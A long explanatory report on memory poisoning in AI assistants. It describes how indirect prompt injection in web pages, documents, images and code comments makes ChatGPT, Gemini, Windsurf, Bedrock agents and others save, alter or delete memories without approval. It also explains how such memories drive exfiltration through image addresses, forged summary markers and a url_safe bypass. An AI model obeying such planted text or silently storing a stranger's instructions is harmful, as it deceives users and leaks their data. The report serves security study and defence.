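# Long-term memory writes in AI assistants and the approval step they bypass

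## What assistant memory is and why writing to it is an action

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have long-term memory, which is text about the user that they store in one conversation and can read in later ones. If a user mentions that she is vegetarian, the assistant can suggest recipes without meat months later. Assistants also read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, and text from these sources can end up in memory as though the user had said it. An assistant that asks the user before sending an email will often save such text to memory without asking.

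### How a model without state comes to remember

A language model on its own takes in text (the prompt), produces more text, and retains nothing between requests. Within a conversation it appears to remember only because the surrounding software resends everything said so far with each new message. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, call this short-term memory, and it ends with the session. In principle the software could resend every conversation a user has ever had. Milam and Lee (2025), who work on Google's cloud tools for developers, object that putting whole transcripts in the prompt makes every answer slower and more expensive.

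So developers keep a much smaller set of notes. A write step adds short pieces of text to a store, which may be a database or just a file. When a new conversation begins, a retrieval step picks out the notes that seem relevant, and the software pastes them into the prompt next to the user's message. The model reads them like any other text. In a 2024 post on his blog, Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that ChatGPT placed saved memories at the end of the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that the developer supplies for every conversation. That position is privileged because developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than anything else they read.

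Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put the arrangement into two lines. The first describes the write:

M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

Here M is the store as it stands before the conversation. U is the input, a pair (q, d) made up of the user's request q and whatever material d the user attaches or links to. W is the writing mechanism, which takes the input and the current store and returns new memories, possibly none. The sign ∪ joins two sets, so M' is the old store plus the new memories. The second line describes an answer in some later conversation:

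y = G(U', R(U', M'))

U' is the new input, and R is the retrieval mechanism, which selects memories from M' that seem relevant to U'. G is the language model, which generates the answer y from U' and the selected memories.

The document d appears in the first line but not the second. Most of the security problem arises because W reads all of U, including the part that a stranger may have written, and only what W extracted from d is left when the model produces y.

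The notation leaves out changes and deletions, because a union can only add entries. *ER-MIA* (2026), a study of attacks on memory systems, describes a product called Mem0 in which a language model decides whether to add, update or delete entries, and an attacker who can steer that decision can have correct memories removed. Rehberger got ChatGPT to delete all its stored memories. The term "memory write" therefore covers any addition, change or deletion in long-term memory, whatever component makes it.

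W and R also differ between products. The model may issue the command to save during the conversation, or a separate process may decide later what to keep. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes ChatGPT's shift from the first method towards the second between 2024 and 2026. To retrieve memories, some systems rank them by how close their meaning is to the user's question, and some have another model choose. Others load the entire store every time, so a single bad note reaches every conversation the user has. Dash and colleagues distinguish notes that hold facts about the user from records of past tasks and from stored procedures. An agent loads a stored procedure and follows it step by step, so a bad entry there directly changes what the agent does.

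### Tool calls, approval and text from strangers

A model produces only text, so it acts on the world through tool calls. It writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the arguments the tool needs (for a mail tool, the recipient and the message), and the surrounding software carries out the request. The software can pause before doing so. Under per-action approval, it must wait for the user to confirm the particular action. For example, when the assistant drafts an email, the software shows the user the address and text and sends the email only after the user clicks to confirm.

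In the version of ChatGPT that Embrace The Red examined, saving a memory was also a tool call. The software ran the tool, named "bio", without asking the user, although it could have included an approval step before the call. A small "Memory updated" notice appeared afterwards, which the user could click to see what had changed. This leaves the user with more work than a question beforehand would, since she has to spot the notice, open it, recognise that something is wrong and then undo the change.

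This matters mainly because people other than the user can trigger a write through indirect prompt injection. They hide instructions in content that an assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. The model treats that line as an instruction, although the recruiter meant the whole CV as data.

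Older computer systems had the same weakness, and engineers could often repair it by separating commands from data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. A redesign in the 1980s stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel. David C argues that this repair isn't available for language models. Programmers can make it impossible for a database engine to confuse instructions with data, but a model takes in both as a single run of text and predicts what comes next.

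Developers do label the parts of that text, for example as the user's words or a tool's output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests how much those labels affect the model's internal representation of the text. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. In an ordinary conversation about gardening, style overrode the labels. The classifiers gave text in the style of the model's private reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, both before and after the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as the user's words. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% where they measured the most.

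The 2% matters as well as the 70%. Plenty of injections fail, and David C argues that training and better labelling reduce the risk without removing it. Memory is open to this confusion because the write step is meant to pick up remarks a user makes about herself, and a line in a web page can sound like one. An attacker who has no access to the store can therefore get the assistant to save content the attacker chose. This is called memory poisoning.

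### One false preference, from March to May

Suppose that in March a user named Ines asks her assistant to summarise an article about keeping coffee beans fresh. The article is on the website of a company that sells coffee grinders under the fictional brand Ostrel. The company has added text to the page, too faint for a human reader to notice, to make assistants record that their users like its grinders. The assistant writes a decent summary, but it also saves a note that the user prefers Ostrel grinders. In the notation, q is the request for a summary, d is the article, and W(U, M) contains one false sentence.

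Ines reads the summary and deletes the conversation, but the note stays. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, and deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory that came from it. The note would also remain if Ostrel took the article down that evening.

In May her old grinder breaks, and she asks which one to buy for under 150 euros (U'). The retrieval step compares her question with the store, finds a note about grinders, and adds it to the prompt. The note looks like a preference she stated, so the model does what a good assistant should and puts the Ostrel model at the top of the list, emphasizing its strengths. Ines buys it. Every specification in the answer may be correct, but the recommendation relies on a preference that she never expressed and that the answer need not mention.

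Three things had to go right for Ostrel: the write had to succeed, the later question had to bring the note back, and the note had to affect the model's answer. Pulipaka and colleagues score each stage as 1 or 0 and multiply the scores, so the attack counts as a failure if any stage fails. Measured success rates for the stages vary a good deal between models.

Companies are already trying to plant memories in assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make assistants remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The companies were real businesses, in fields that included health and finance, and one was a security vendor. Unlike Ostrel's method, which placed the words inside a document, theirs used "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in,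 so the words arrived as the user's own message. Microsoft says the prompts' effect varied by assistant and over time, but it counted only attempts, so the figures don't show how many memories were saved or whether anyone was harmed. The attempts do show an ordinary commercial motive, since being remembered favourably is worth money, and ready-made software for planting such memories is free.

### Why a write has consequences when nothing seems to happen

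Saving a memory doesn't visibly change the conversation, whereas sending an email has an effect another person can see. This is presumably why designers let assistants save memories without approval, but it is a poor reason because the memory can still have an effect later. The delay also makes the cause harder to trace, since Ines has no reason in May to think about an article on coffee beans.

The effect can also recur. An ordinary injection works only while the hidden text is in the model's context, so an attacker who wants to influence ten conversations has to get the text into all ten. Dash and colleagues point out that a poisoned memory needs only one successful write. If the assistant retrieves memories by relevance, the Ostrel note will not surface when Ines asks about her tax return. This limits the damage, but it also means the note appears only where it looks natural.

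The note also outlasts its source. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) puts this at the centre of the problem, because an agent can use the result of an encounter after the original input has gone. Dash and colleagues report that current systems have no robust way of tracking the origin of stored entries, so someone who later inspects the store will find a sentence about grinders and probably nothing to show where it came from.

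### The objection that only the later action matters

A sceptic can accept all of this and still see no need to guard memory writes. On this view, a memory is only text in a database, and it harms nobody unless the assistant later does something such as upload a file or spend money. The software can ask for approval at that point, so writing to memory can stay convenient.

The vendors' early responses fit this view without stating it explicitly. OpenAI closed Rehberger's 2024 report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. When he showed a similar attack on Gemini, in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Google rated both its likelihood and impact as low. Rehberger answered that the impact on an individual could still be significant, because false memories may influence that person's later interactions and decisions.

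The sceptic is right about some attacks. Pulipaka and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a planted memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular server. If the assistant has to show the server's address before each upload, the user has a fair chance of catching the attack, even if the memory store is badly compromised.

But people often want an answer from an assistant, and an answer involves no action to approve. OpenAI presents memory as a way to tailor product recommendations and travel plans, so memory is meant to change answers. According to its help page, memory can also shape the queries ChatGPT sends to a search engine. A false preference could then bias the evidence as well as the conclusion. For example, the assistant might search for reviews of Ostrel grinders and cite the ones it finds.

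Approval does little better when there is an action to approve but a memory has already shaped its content. If Ines's assistant places the order itself, subject to her consent, the approval box shows an Ostrel grinder, 139 euros and her home address. These details are accurate, and she did ask for a grinder. But the box doesn't show that the memory influenced which grinder was chosen, because it lists the arguments of a tool call without the reasons for them. Pulipaka and colleagues call this pattern "contextual assimilation". In their experiments, poisoned memories worked best when they resembled useful background, such as a preference or a constraint, because the model could then act on them while still appearing to do what the user had asked.

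The product could also show its reasons. ChatGPT partly does this with a "Sources" list that may appear under a personalised answer and can include saved memories. The list would help Ines if she opened it, but she has little reason to check a recommendation that looks sensible, and OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor behind a response. In March she could have said at once whether she prefers Ostrel grinders, but by May she would have to judge whether this is a good grinder, and she is asking the assistant because she doesn't know.

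## The paths by which memories are written, and what approval covers

The software could have asked Ines in March whether she prefers Ostrel grinders only if there had been a moment when the note was ready but not yet stored and Ines was still there to answer. Whether such a moment exists depends on how the product writes its memories. Dash and colleagues distinguish four routes, which they call write channels, by what triggers the write and what determines its content. One is a direct write, in which an explicit instruction to remember something dictates the content. The other three are inferred writes, in which the model or a background process chooses the content.

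### Writes made during the conversation

In a direct write, the user's instruction starts the write and supplies the wording, as when she tells her assistant to remember that she doesn't own a car. The model adds no judgement of its own. But nothing in this channel checks that the instruction came from the user. Dash and colleagues describe a web page that tells the agent to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor verification. The agent stores this as the user's preference and skips the verification in later sessions.

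An assistant could easily ask the user to approve a direct write, because the write happens at a definite moment while she is present and is usually only a sentence or two long. The question is a small nuisance when she has just dictated the memory. But when she only asked for a summary of a web page, it gives her good reason to wonder why the assistant is trying to record something about her login habits.

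Other writes need no instruction to remember anything. Developers often give the model a standing policy, in the system prompt, to save relevant or important information. Dash and colleagues found such a policy in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. Anything the agent reads during a task can then trigger a write, and the model decides whether the content qualifies. An attacker only has to make a false statement look useful. In one of the researchers' examples, a document about network administration describes re-entering login details at a certain web address as standard procedure. The address belongs to an attacker, but the agent takes the statement for company policy and stores it.

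The software could ask before saving here too, but the user may be less able to answer. Ines knows which grinders she prefers, but an employee who sees a sentence about her company's network may not know whether it is true, and it did come from a document she asked the assistant to read. A vague policy also leads to more writes, so she would have to answer more questions.

In both channels, the model can save a memory through a tool call. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, a post from August 2025, describes a code editor whose built-in AI agent, Cascade, could make that call without the user's approval. Rehberger noticed a create_memory tool in the agent's system prompt and wondered whether a person would have to approve its use. He put an injection into a comment in a C program and had the agent analyse the file. The agent called the tool and saved his text without asking him. A small sign appeared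 at the bottom right of the window, but he had to click through the settings to read what the agent had stored.

Because Windsurf also loaded images from untrusted web addresses, the saved instructions could make the agent request an invisible image from an outside server and include details of the conversation in the request. Security researchers call this kind of leak exfiltration. Rehberger confirmed from his server log that the details arrived. Because the instructions were in memory, they could cause the same leak in later conversations.

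Rehberger reported the problem on 30 May 2025. Windsurf acknowledged the report within days but did not answer his further inquiries, so he published about three months later. The company then promised fixes without giving a date.

Windsurf could have asked the developer to approve the tool call before running it. Rehberger recommends that agents suggest memories instead of adding them, as he says the coding agents Devin and Manus already did. The sign in the corner was a poor substitute for approval. Rehberger, a specialist in this kind of attack, writes that during his regular use the agent sometimes added memories that he didn't notice right away.

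### Writes made when the conversation is over

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long conversation nears that limit, or when a session ends, an agent may condense the history and store the result. Dash and colleagues call this compaction. A system event triggers the write, and the content depends on the compaction prompt and what the model selects as it summarises.

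Outsiders can influence both when compaction happens and what it keeps. A long document fills the available space, so an attacker can make it long enough to trigger compaction while the planted text is still in the conversation. Repetition helps that text survive. If a document says several times, in different words, that returning users need no two-factor check, the model may treat the claim as important and keep it. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has a compaction threshold of 2,200 characters, only a few hundred words, so the attacker doesn't need much text.

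In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a write of this kind on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents. The team made a travel chatbot that could book and cancel trips and read websites. When memory is on, a language model summarises each session after the user closes it or it times out, and Bedrock places the summary among the system instructions of later sessions. Developers can set Bedrock to keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

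In the demonstration, an attacker persuades the victim to give the chatbot a link. The chatbot fetches the page, and its text enters the conversation record as the result of a tool call. After the session, the software pastes this record into the summarising prompt, between markers that show where the conversation begins and ends. The page contains forged copies of those markers, which make the conversation appear to the summarising model to end partway through the page. The attacker's next lines then look like part of the developer's instructions. The page also includes another fake exchange that repeats those lines.

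The chatbot's reply to the victim looked normal because the attacker's text was written for the summariser and was unrelated to her question. The summary listed her real goals, along with the attacker's instructions under an invented topic. Bedrock saved every topic automatically. When the victim returned several days later to book a trip, the agent made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server by requesting a web address that contained them.

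No tool call saved this memory, so a rule requiring approval for tool calls would not have stopped the write. The later theft did use a tool call, but only to fetch a web page, which a designer might well class as harmless reading. Bedrock's default summary template also helped the attacker, because it contained the instruction to "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation" and no warning about text from websites.

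Unit 42 reported a single demonstration, on Amazon's Nova Premier model, and gave no success rate. The team had not turned on Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter, which can screen for prompt attacks. Amazon replied that turning it on gives effective protection. Unit 42 agreed that Bedrock's built-in protections can mitigate this attack, and did not consider it a vulnerability in Bedrock. But a filter checks for signs of manipulation, and a plausible false statement like the one about the company network may contain none.

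If the session timed out because the user had left, the software couldn't have asked her to approve the summary when it was written. It could have held the summary until her next visit, but she would then have had to read a detailed account of an old conversation and pick out the part that wasn't hers, probably while trying to book a trip.

Some developers leave memory to an external manager such as Mem0, a separate program that processes conversations and selects what to store. With a memory tool such as Windsurf's, the assistant's model makes a call during the conversation, and the software that runs its tools can hold the call until the user agrees. Mem0 works from the conversation afterwards. The assistant makes no call to save anything, so a confirmation rule for its tools doesn't apply, and the conversation doesn't show the save. The developer can still require approval, but has to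 build it into the manager, for example by keeping new entries in a queue until the user has reviewed them.

ChatGPT has moved in the same direction. According to OpenAI, when it launched saved memories in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote them only during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added what it calls dreaming, a background process that draws memories from the user's chat history. A more capable version launched in June 2026, according to the technology site Thurrott. Dreaming also revises stored memories. Once a trip is over, a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a memory that she went there, without her having to send a message about it.

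This example is a fair argument against asking for approval every time. OpenAI says that saved memories tended to go stale, and few users would want to approve a change of tense. But a process that can correct a date without approval can also add a false preference. It may also draw on a lot of text written by other people. OpenAI lists files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources from which ChatGPT can remember details, depending on the user's plan and region, and strangers write much of the email people receive.

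### Writes that turn a finished task into a procedure

Hermes can also turn a finished task into a stored procedure, which its developers call a skill. According to Dash and colleagues, this can happen when the agent works out a new workflow, recovers from an error, receives a correction from the user or completes a task successfully. The agent itself decides whether to store a procedure and what it should contain. If the user asks for the skill, the write is direct.

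In the researchers' example, a file describes how someone set up a data pipeline. One of the steps downloads a configuration file from an outside address that the attacker controls. The agent treats the description as a successful workflow and writes a skill that includes the download. From then on, it fetches the attacker's file whenever it sets up a pipeline.

A user might still be present when a task ends, so the software could show her the skill before storing it. But she would have more to judge than Ines would. The steps may all look ordinary, and downloading a configuration file is normal for a pipeline. She would have to know the correct address to catch the attack.

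Hermes also revises its skills as it uses them, and her approval of the original skill would not cover these revisions unless the software prompted her again. Dash and colleagues argue that Hermes treats every step that ran without an error as validated, so the planted download becomes more trusted each time it works, and later steps may come to depend on it. They infer this from the design of Hermes. Their experiments check only one follow-up session after each write, which is too few to measure how a skill changes over many uses.

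### No check between decision and storage

Dash and colleagues trace successful attacks to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model. It has the familiar difficulty of distinguishing instructions from data, and when text from several sources shares one context, it cannot reliably identify which source a claim came from. Two more are in the prompts that developers write: vague rules about what to save, and compaction prompts that do not separate trusted from untrusted material.

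The remaining five concern the system's architecture. Agents put the user's messages, web pages, tool results and old memories into one shared context, so a stranger's text sits beside the user's when the model decides what to save. Outsiders can trigger compaction with long inputs, and revising a skill can entrench a bad step. The last two are the same gap in different places. The software typically stores whatever the model has decided to save without validating it, and the researchers list this once for the first three channels and again for skills.

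A model can be wrong about who asked for an email or a memory, but only the email has a confirmation box where someone might notice the mistake. Better models and more precise prompts would reduce the number of bad decisions, but without validation, the remaining errors would still reach the memory store.

A program could validate each proposed memory, without involving a person, by comparing it with rules about what the assistant may keep. Some consumer products already do a little of this. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, an undated help page, says Gemini won't save information when Google's systems detect a possible violation of its terms of service. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists things that Claude does not store, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

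So vendors can put a check in this position, but these checks cover what a memory is about, not who supplied it. A note that Ines likes a brand of coffee grinder breaks no rule and reveals nothing sensitive, so it would presumably pass both.

The list of weaknesses comes from an analysis of how agents work. Dash and colleagues tested attacks only on OpenClaw and Hermes, where poisoned writes succeeded through every channel the agents had. They did not audit ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, whose vendors may have undisclosed defences.

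### What current products ask and what they show

Vendors describe several different arrangements as user control. Under approval, the assistant saves a memory only after the user agrees to it. Under notice, the assistant tells the user that it has saved or is saving something, and leaves it to her to object. Consent to a feature is broader than either, since the user agrees once to memory in general and the product then writes any number of memories on that basis.

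Google gives users very different controls over Gemini's actions and its memory. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists four settings for how often Gemini asks permission before it takes actions: "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". Its description of Memory includes no equivalent of "Allow once". Gemini uses past chats to generate what Google calls personalised insights, and users can turn the feature off or edit a summary of what Gemini understands about them.

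Even consent to the feature itself can be weak. The notice lists Memory among the features for which Google relies on the user's consent under European Union and United Kingdom data protection law. But when Google brought the setting for past chats to Canada, it was on by default, so a Canadian user could have had a memory without choosing to have one.

Anthropic says that Claude can generate memory from the user's chats. A Syracuse University guide adds that Claude remembers something immediately when asked to, and picks up other details over time. Projects keep their memory separate, and for these Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* describes an editable summary that Claude writes at the end of each day. Anthropic also has a setting for sensitive topics. A user who turns it on agrees in advance to Claude saving memories on those topics, and sees a notice each time it saves one.

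| Product and date of evidence | What triggers a write | What the user sees | When consent comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October 2026 (OpenAI) | A request to remember; ChatGPT's own choice of useful context; continual updates to a summary | A memory summary in settings; "Sources" under some answers; no notice documented at the time of the write | Before, through the Memory setting; correction and deletion come after. No approval of single memories documented |
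| Gemini, Memory feature, October 2026 (Google) | Gemini draws insights from past chats | A memory summary, where available | Before, for the feature as a whole; editing and deletion come after. No approval of single memories documented |
| Gemini, saved info, undated (Google) | The user types an entry in settings or asks for one in a chat | The entry in settings; usually a "Your saved info" label under answers that use it | Before, when she types the entry herself. No confirmation documented for requests in a chat |
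| Claude, undated (Anthropic, Syracuse University, Engadget) | Details from chats; a request to remember; in projects, the end of the day | Stored memory in settings; a notice for each sensitive topic saved, if that setting is on | Memory is on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans; editing comes after |
| Windsurf, 2025 (Embrace The Red) | The model calls create_memory | A small sign in the corner of the window; the entry in settings | No approval before; inspection after |
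| Hermes, 2026 (Dash and colleagues) | A standing policy; compaction; a finished task | Undocumented in the study | No approval before Hermes stores a skill |

OpenAI and Google probably don't ask users to approve each memory. Their help pages explain at some length how users can review, correct and delete memories, and would likely mention an approval step if there were one. The omission isn't proof, because a help page can leave out a prompt that the product does show. OpenAI's current page, for example, doesn't mention the "Memory updated" notice of 2024, which some users may still see.

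Reviewing memories afterwards also requires being able to see them. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary is high-level and may omit details, including some from sources that it does not display individually. If Ines read her summary in April and found nothing about grinders, she couldn't conclude that ChatGPT had no such note. Choosing "Don't mention this again" would not remove the original source. ChatGPT's older system keeps a list of individual memories, which is easier to inspect. Some users can still switch back to it, but they would lose some of the freshness that OpenAI built the new system to provide.

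ChatGPT users can prevent memory writes in advance by using a temporary chat, which does not create or update memories. Ines could have opened one before asking for the summary of the coffee article, as long as she didn't later save it as a regular chat. This would protect her more than a notice and interrupt her less than a question about each memory. But she would have to suspect the article before reading it, and an article about keeping coffee beans fresh gives her little reason to.

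## The ChatGPT disclosures of 2024 and what was fixed

In May 2024, about a month after OpenAI launched saved memories, Rehberger got ChatGPT to save a stranger's text in much the same way as in the fictional example of Ines and her coffee article. He reported the problem to OpenAI and described it on his blog, Embrace The Red. He and other researchers continued to study it over the next two years, and OpenAI blocked several of the things an attacker could do with a planted memory, but for most of that time an attacker could still use a document to plant one.

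### What worked in May 2024

Rehberger first got ChatGPT to reveal its system prompt, which described the "bio" tool and a special string for calling it. The string was unnecessary, because ChatGPT called the tool when he asked it in ordinary words to remember that he liked cookies. An attacker therefore didn't need to know how the product worked internally. The system prompt also showed a date beside each saved memory. Rehberger couldn't work out what the dates meant, but they weren't the dates when ChatGPT saved the memories, so they would not have helped anyone trace a memory to its source.

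Rehberger then looked for ways to get text written by someone else into ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had just added Connected Apps, which let ChatGPT open documents in Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive. He wrote a Google Doc containing a list of things to remember and referred to it in a chat. ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory and used the memories when he began a new conversation. The list was visible to anyone who opened the document, but he also recorded a version with the instructions hidden in a longer text, and ChatGPT saved even more memories from that one.

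An uploaded image also worked. When he asked ChatGPT to analyse it, ChatGPT followed the instructions in the image and saved the content they specified to memory. This was the first of his demonstrations to succeed.

ChatGPT seemed to have no sensible limit on how much an attacker could write to memory. Rehberger created dozens of false memories at once, and a simple injection could also delete every memory the user had. Deletion may be worse for someone who has used ChatGPT for years, because she can remove a false memory once she finds it but would have to recall the deleted ones herself. OpenAI now lists version history among the saved-memory controls available to some users. That might help, although its help page doesn't explain what a user can restore.

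Rehberger also noticed that ChatGPT sometimes called tools at random, so a user who sees an unexpected "Memory updated" notice can't tell from the notice alone whether an attack or an ordinary error caused it.

### Why web browsing was harder

The third route, browsing, failed at first. ChatGPT retrieved the text of Rehberger's test page but refused to call the memory tool. Injections through web pages had been easy the year before, so he suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a defence.

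He first thought it was an enforced control, meaning a rule in the software around the model. For example, the software could block all tool calls for the rest of a conversation once ChatGPT has opened a web page. The rule would apply whatever the page said, so rewording it would not help an attacker.

Other defences rely on a model. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in web pages, or a second model can check the text for instructions. Either way, the outcome depends on the exact wording, so rewording an instruction may change it.

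Rehberger then tried a different wording. ChatGPT often obeyed web pages that asked it to create an image, so he wrote a page that asked for an image and then for a memory. ChatGPT did both at least two or three times. He also succeeded a few times, less reliably, with instructions that took effect only after a later message from the user. Even one success showed that ChatGPT had no enforced ban on saving memories after browsing, because such a ban would have blocked every attempt. The successes didn't show why his earlier attempts had failed. Rehberger guessed that OpenAI was using a second model as a check, but he couldn't confirm it.

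The resistance didn't last long. Embrace The Red's follow-up, *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, reported that web pages for adding and deleting memories worked "close to 100%" of the time, but didn't give the number of attempts. One page was less reliable when the user already had memories, so the follow-up included another for that case. The pages used ordinary English, without special characters or an automated search for effective wording.

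### Whether an unauthorised write is a security flaw

OpenAI closed the May report as a model safety issue, and Rehberger wrote that he would like to understand why. The most likely explanation is in the rules of OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. OpenAI says there that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It excludes issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they also have a directly verifiable effect on security. TechTarget quoted the same exclusion when the programme launched in 2023, so OpenAI didn't write it to deal with memory.

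The rule makes sense for most of what it covers. If someone talks ChatGPT into being rude, no programmer can fix it by correcting a line of code. A memory injection also begins with a failure of the model. On this view, Rehberger had found another example of a weakness OpenAI already knew about, and the people who needed to know were the researchers who improve the models.

Rehberger objected that the write damages the integrity of the user's memories and affects all her future conversations. Security engineers try to stop outsiders from reading data (confidentiality), altering it (integrity) or making it unavailable (availability). A planted memory alters the user's data without her permission, and a mass deletion makes it unavailable, whether the attacker guessed a password or wrote a persuasive document.

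The exception in OpenAI's rules also supports his argument. Anyone could verify the effect of the write because the new entries appeared in the user's settings. OpenAI's examples of model safety issues all concern the model's output, such as bad advice or malicious code, and none involves a change to the user's stored data.

A fix did not require a better model. Rehberger proposed that ChatGPT always ask before deleting all of a user's memories, and that OpenAI limit how many memories a single request can add. OpenAI already had a confirmation step for custom versions of ChatGPT, but the built-in memory tool lacked one. According to Embrace The Red, people who build custom versions can mark an action as consequential, and the user then decides whether it goes ahead.

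The same damage can come from cross-site request forgery, which web developers have always called a vulnerability. Lukasz Olejnik describes an attack of this kind that affects users of Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. A malicious page uses a logged-in user's session to send ChatGPT a background request that plants a note in her ChatGPT memory. The attack doesn't require the model to make a mistake, but the note could be word for word the same as one planted by a document.

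A memory injection has two causes. The model misreads the document, and the software then changes the user's stored data without asking. "Model safety issue" describes the misreading well enough, but the software's failure is an ordinary missing check. OpenAI could reasonably say that it sorts reports by cause because the cause determines who can fix them, but its rules would send a report of the missing check to a feedback form on model behaviour, with no reward.

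OpenAI has since made room for such reports without conceding that they describe security vulnerabilities. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose real risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It covers third-party text that hijacks an agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. Rehberger's later web pages would have met that threshold, but his first ones probably would not have. It is less clear whether a false memory alone would qualify, because the announcement doesn't mention memory. A researcher who got ChatGPT to record a preference for Ostrel grinders would have to argue that saving the note was a harmful action.

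### SpAIware and the leak through images

In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration with a security impact that was harder to dispute. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the attack, which combined a planted memory with an older way to exfiltrate data.

The older method sent the user's words out as part of an image's address. Rehberger, who would use the same method on Windsurf in 2025, reported it to OpenAI in April 2023. In December 2023 OpenAI added a check called url_safe. Before displaying a link or an image, the app sends the address to OpenAI's servers to check whether it is safe.

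The fix was weak because it relied on each app to check whether an address was safe. The web version of ChatGPT made this check, but the iOS app did not, and Rehberger warned at the time that future apps might not either. The macOS and Android apps then came out in 2024 without it. If OpenAI's servers had removed unsafe addresses from replies before sending them, one fix would have covered every app.

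A planted memory allowed the leak to continue after the conversation ended. In the demonstration, the user asks the macOS app to open a web page, which makes ChatGPT save an instruction to include the attacker's image in its replies, with the user's data in the image's address. From then on, the attacker receives everything the user types and ChatGPT answers in every new conversation.

Per-action approval for tool calls would not have stopped the leak, because an app normally displays images without asking anyone. The sceptic's proposal to guard only the later action therefore depends on designers recognising that displaying an image is an action. OpenAI nevertheless took this approach in September 2024, when it released version 1.2024.247 of the app, which closed the leak through images. Rehberger presented the attack at a security conference on 20 September. According to The Hacker News'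 *Spyware via Memory Function*, OpenAI had rolled memory out to its Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users at the start of that month.

The fix did not prevent unauthorized memory writes. In July, the text on Rehberger's web page no longer worked, but he found other wording that did. When he published in September, he wrote that OpenAI had not fixed the hacking of memories and that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store anything its author chose.

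The Hacker News opened its report by describing a "now-patched" vulnerability that could have let attackers plant spyware in ChatGPT's memory. It explained only further down that OpenAI had closed the route by which data got out, so readers could easily have missed how narrow the fix was. The fix helped anyone whose conversations an attacker wanted to read. But a false preference can work without sending data anywhere, so the Ostrel note would have worked just as well after the update.

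In early October 2024 Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a web page could still write to memory and that data could still leave through addresses that url_safe accepted. He recommended asking users for confirmation before storing memories, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*.

### The browsing model that passed instructions on

By the end of 2024, ChatGPT had stopped reading web pages directly and instead used a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. The security company Tenable presumes in *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* that OpenAI separated the two models to reduce the risk from injections. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) illustrates the separation with a user who had a saved memory to include emojis in responses. SearchGPT couldn't see the memory and answered without emojis.

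The separation failed because SearchGPT had to return its findings to ChatGPT. Tenable's researchers wrote text for a web page that instructed SearchGPT to print further instructions addressed to ChatGPT. SearchGPT included them in its answer, and ChatGPT read the answer and saved the memory. In the notation, the article d no longer reaches the writing mechanism W directly, but W still receives SearchGPT's account of d, which whoever wrote d can influence. Withholding the user's memories from SearchGPT stopped it from reading them but did not affect what ChatGPT would write to memory after reading SearchGPT's answer.

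An attacker can plant the injection in a comment on someone else's website. Tenable tested this with comments on blogs it had set up itself. Ostrel could do the same under an article in a respected coffee magazine, and Ines would have no reason to distrust the magazine.

Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024. OpenAI referred it several times to Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts its bug bounty, which Tenable said it couldn't use. Tenable sent OpenAI the full details of the flaw on 30 December. It asked for a status update six times from January to mid-March, and its timeline records no answer. Tenable published the advisory with the flaw unpatched. The advisory still lists no fix, although Tenable may not have updated it.

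*HackedGPT*, a wider report that Tenable published in November 2025, has seven findings, including the memory injection. Another is that ChatGPT can find the attacker's site while searching for an answer, so the user doesn't have to name a web page. A third is a display bug that hid the instructions SearchGPT had passed on, so the user saw a harmless-looking reply while ChatGPT also read the hidden instructions.

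Tenable also found a way past url_safe, which accepted any address at bing.com, including the ones Bing's search results use to redirect to other websites. Tenable reported this in December 2024, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025). An attacker can't attach a user's words to such an address, so the researchers prepared one address for each letter of the alphabet and had ChatGPT use them to spell out the data. When a planted memory repeated the instruction, private information leaked whenever the user sent a message, in any conversation. This recreated most of SpAIware, which OpenAI had stopped more than a year before.

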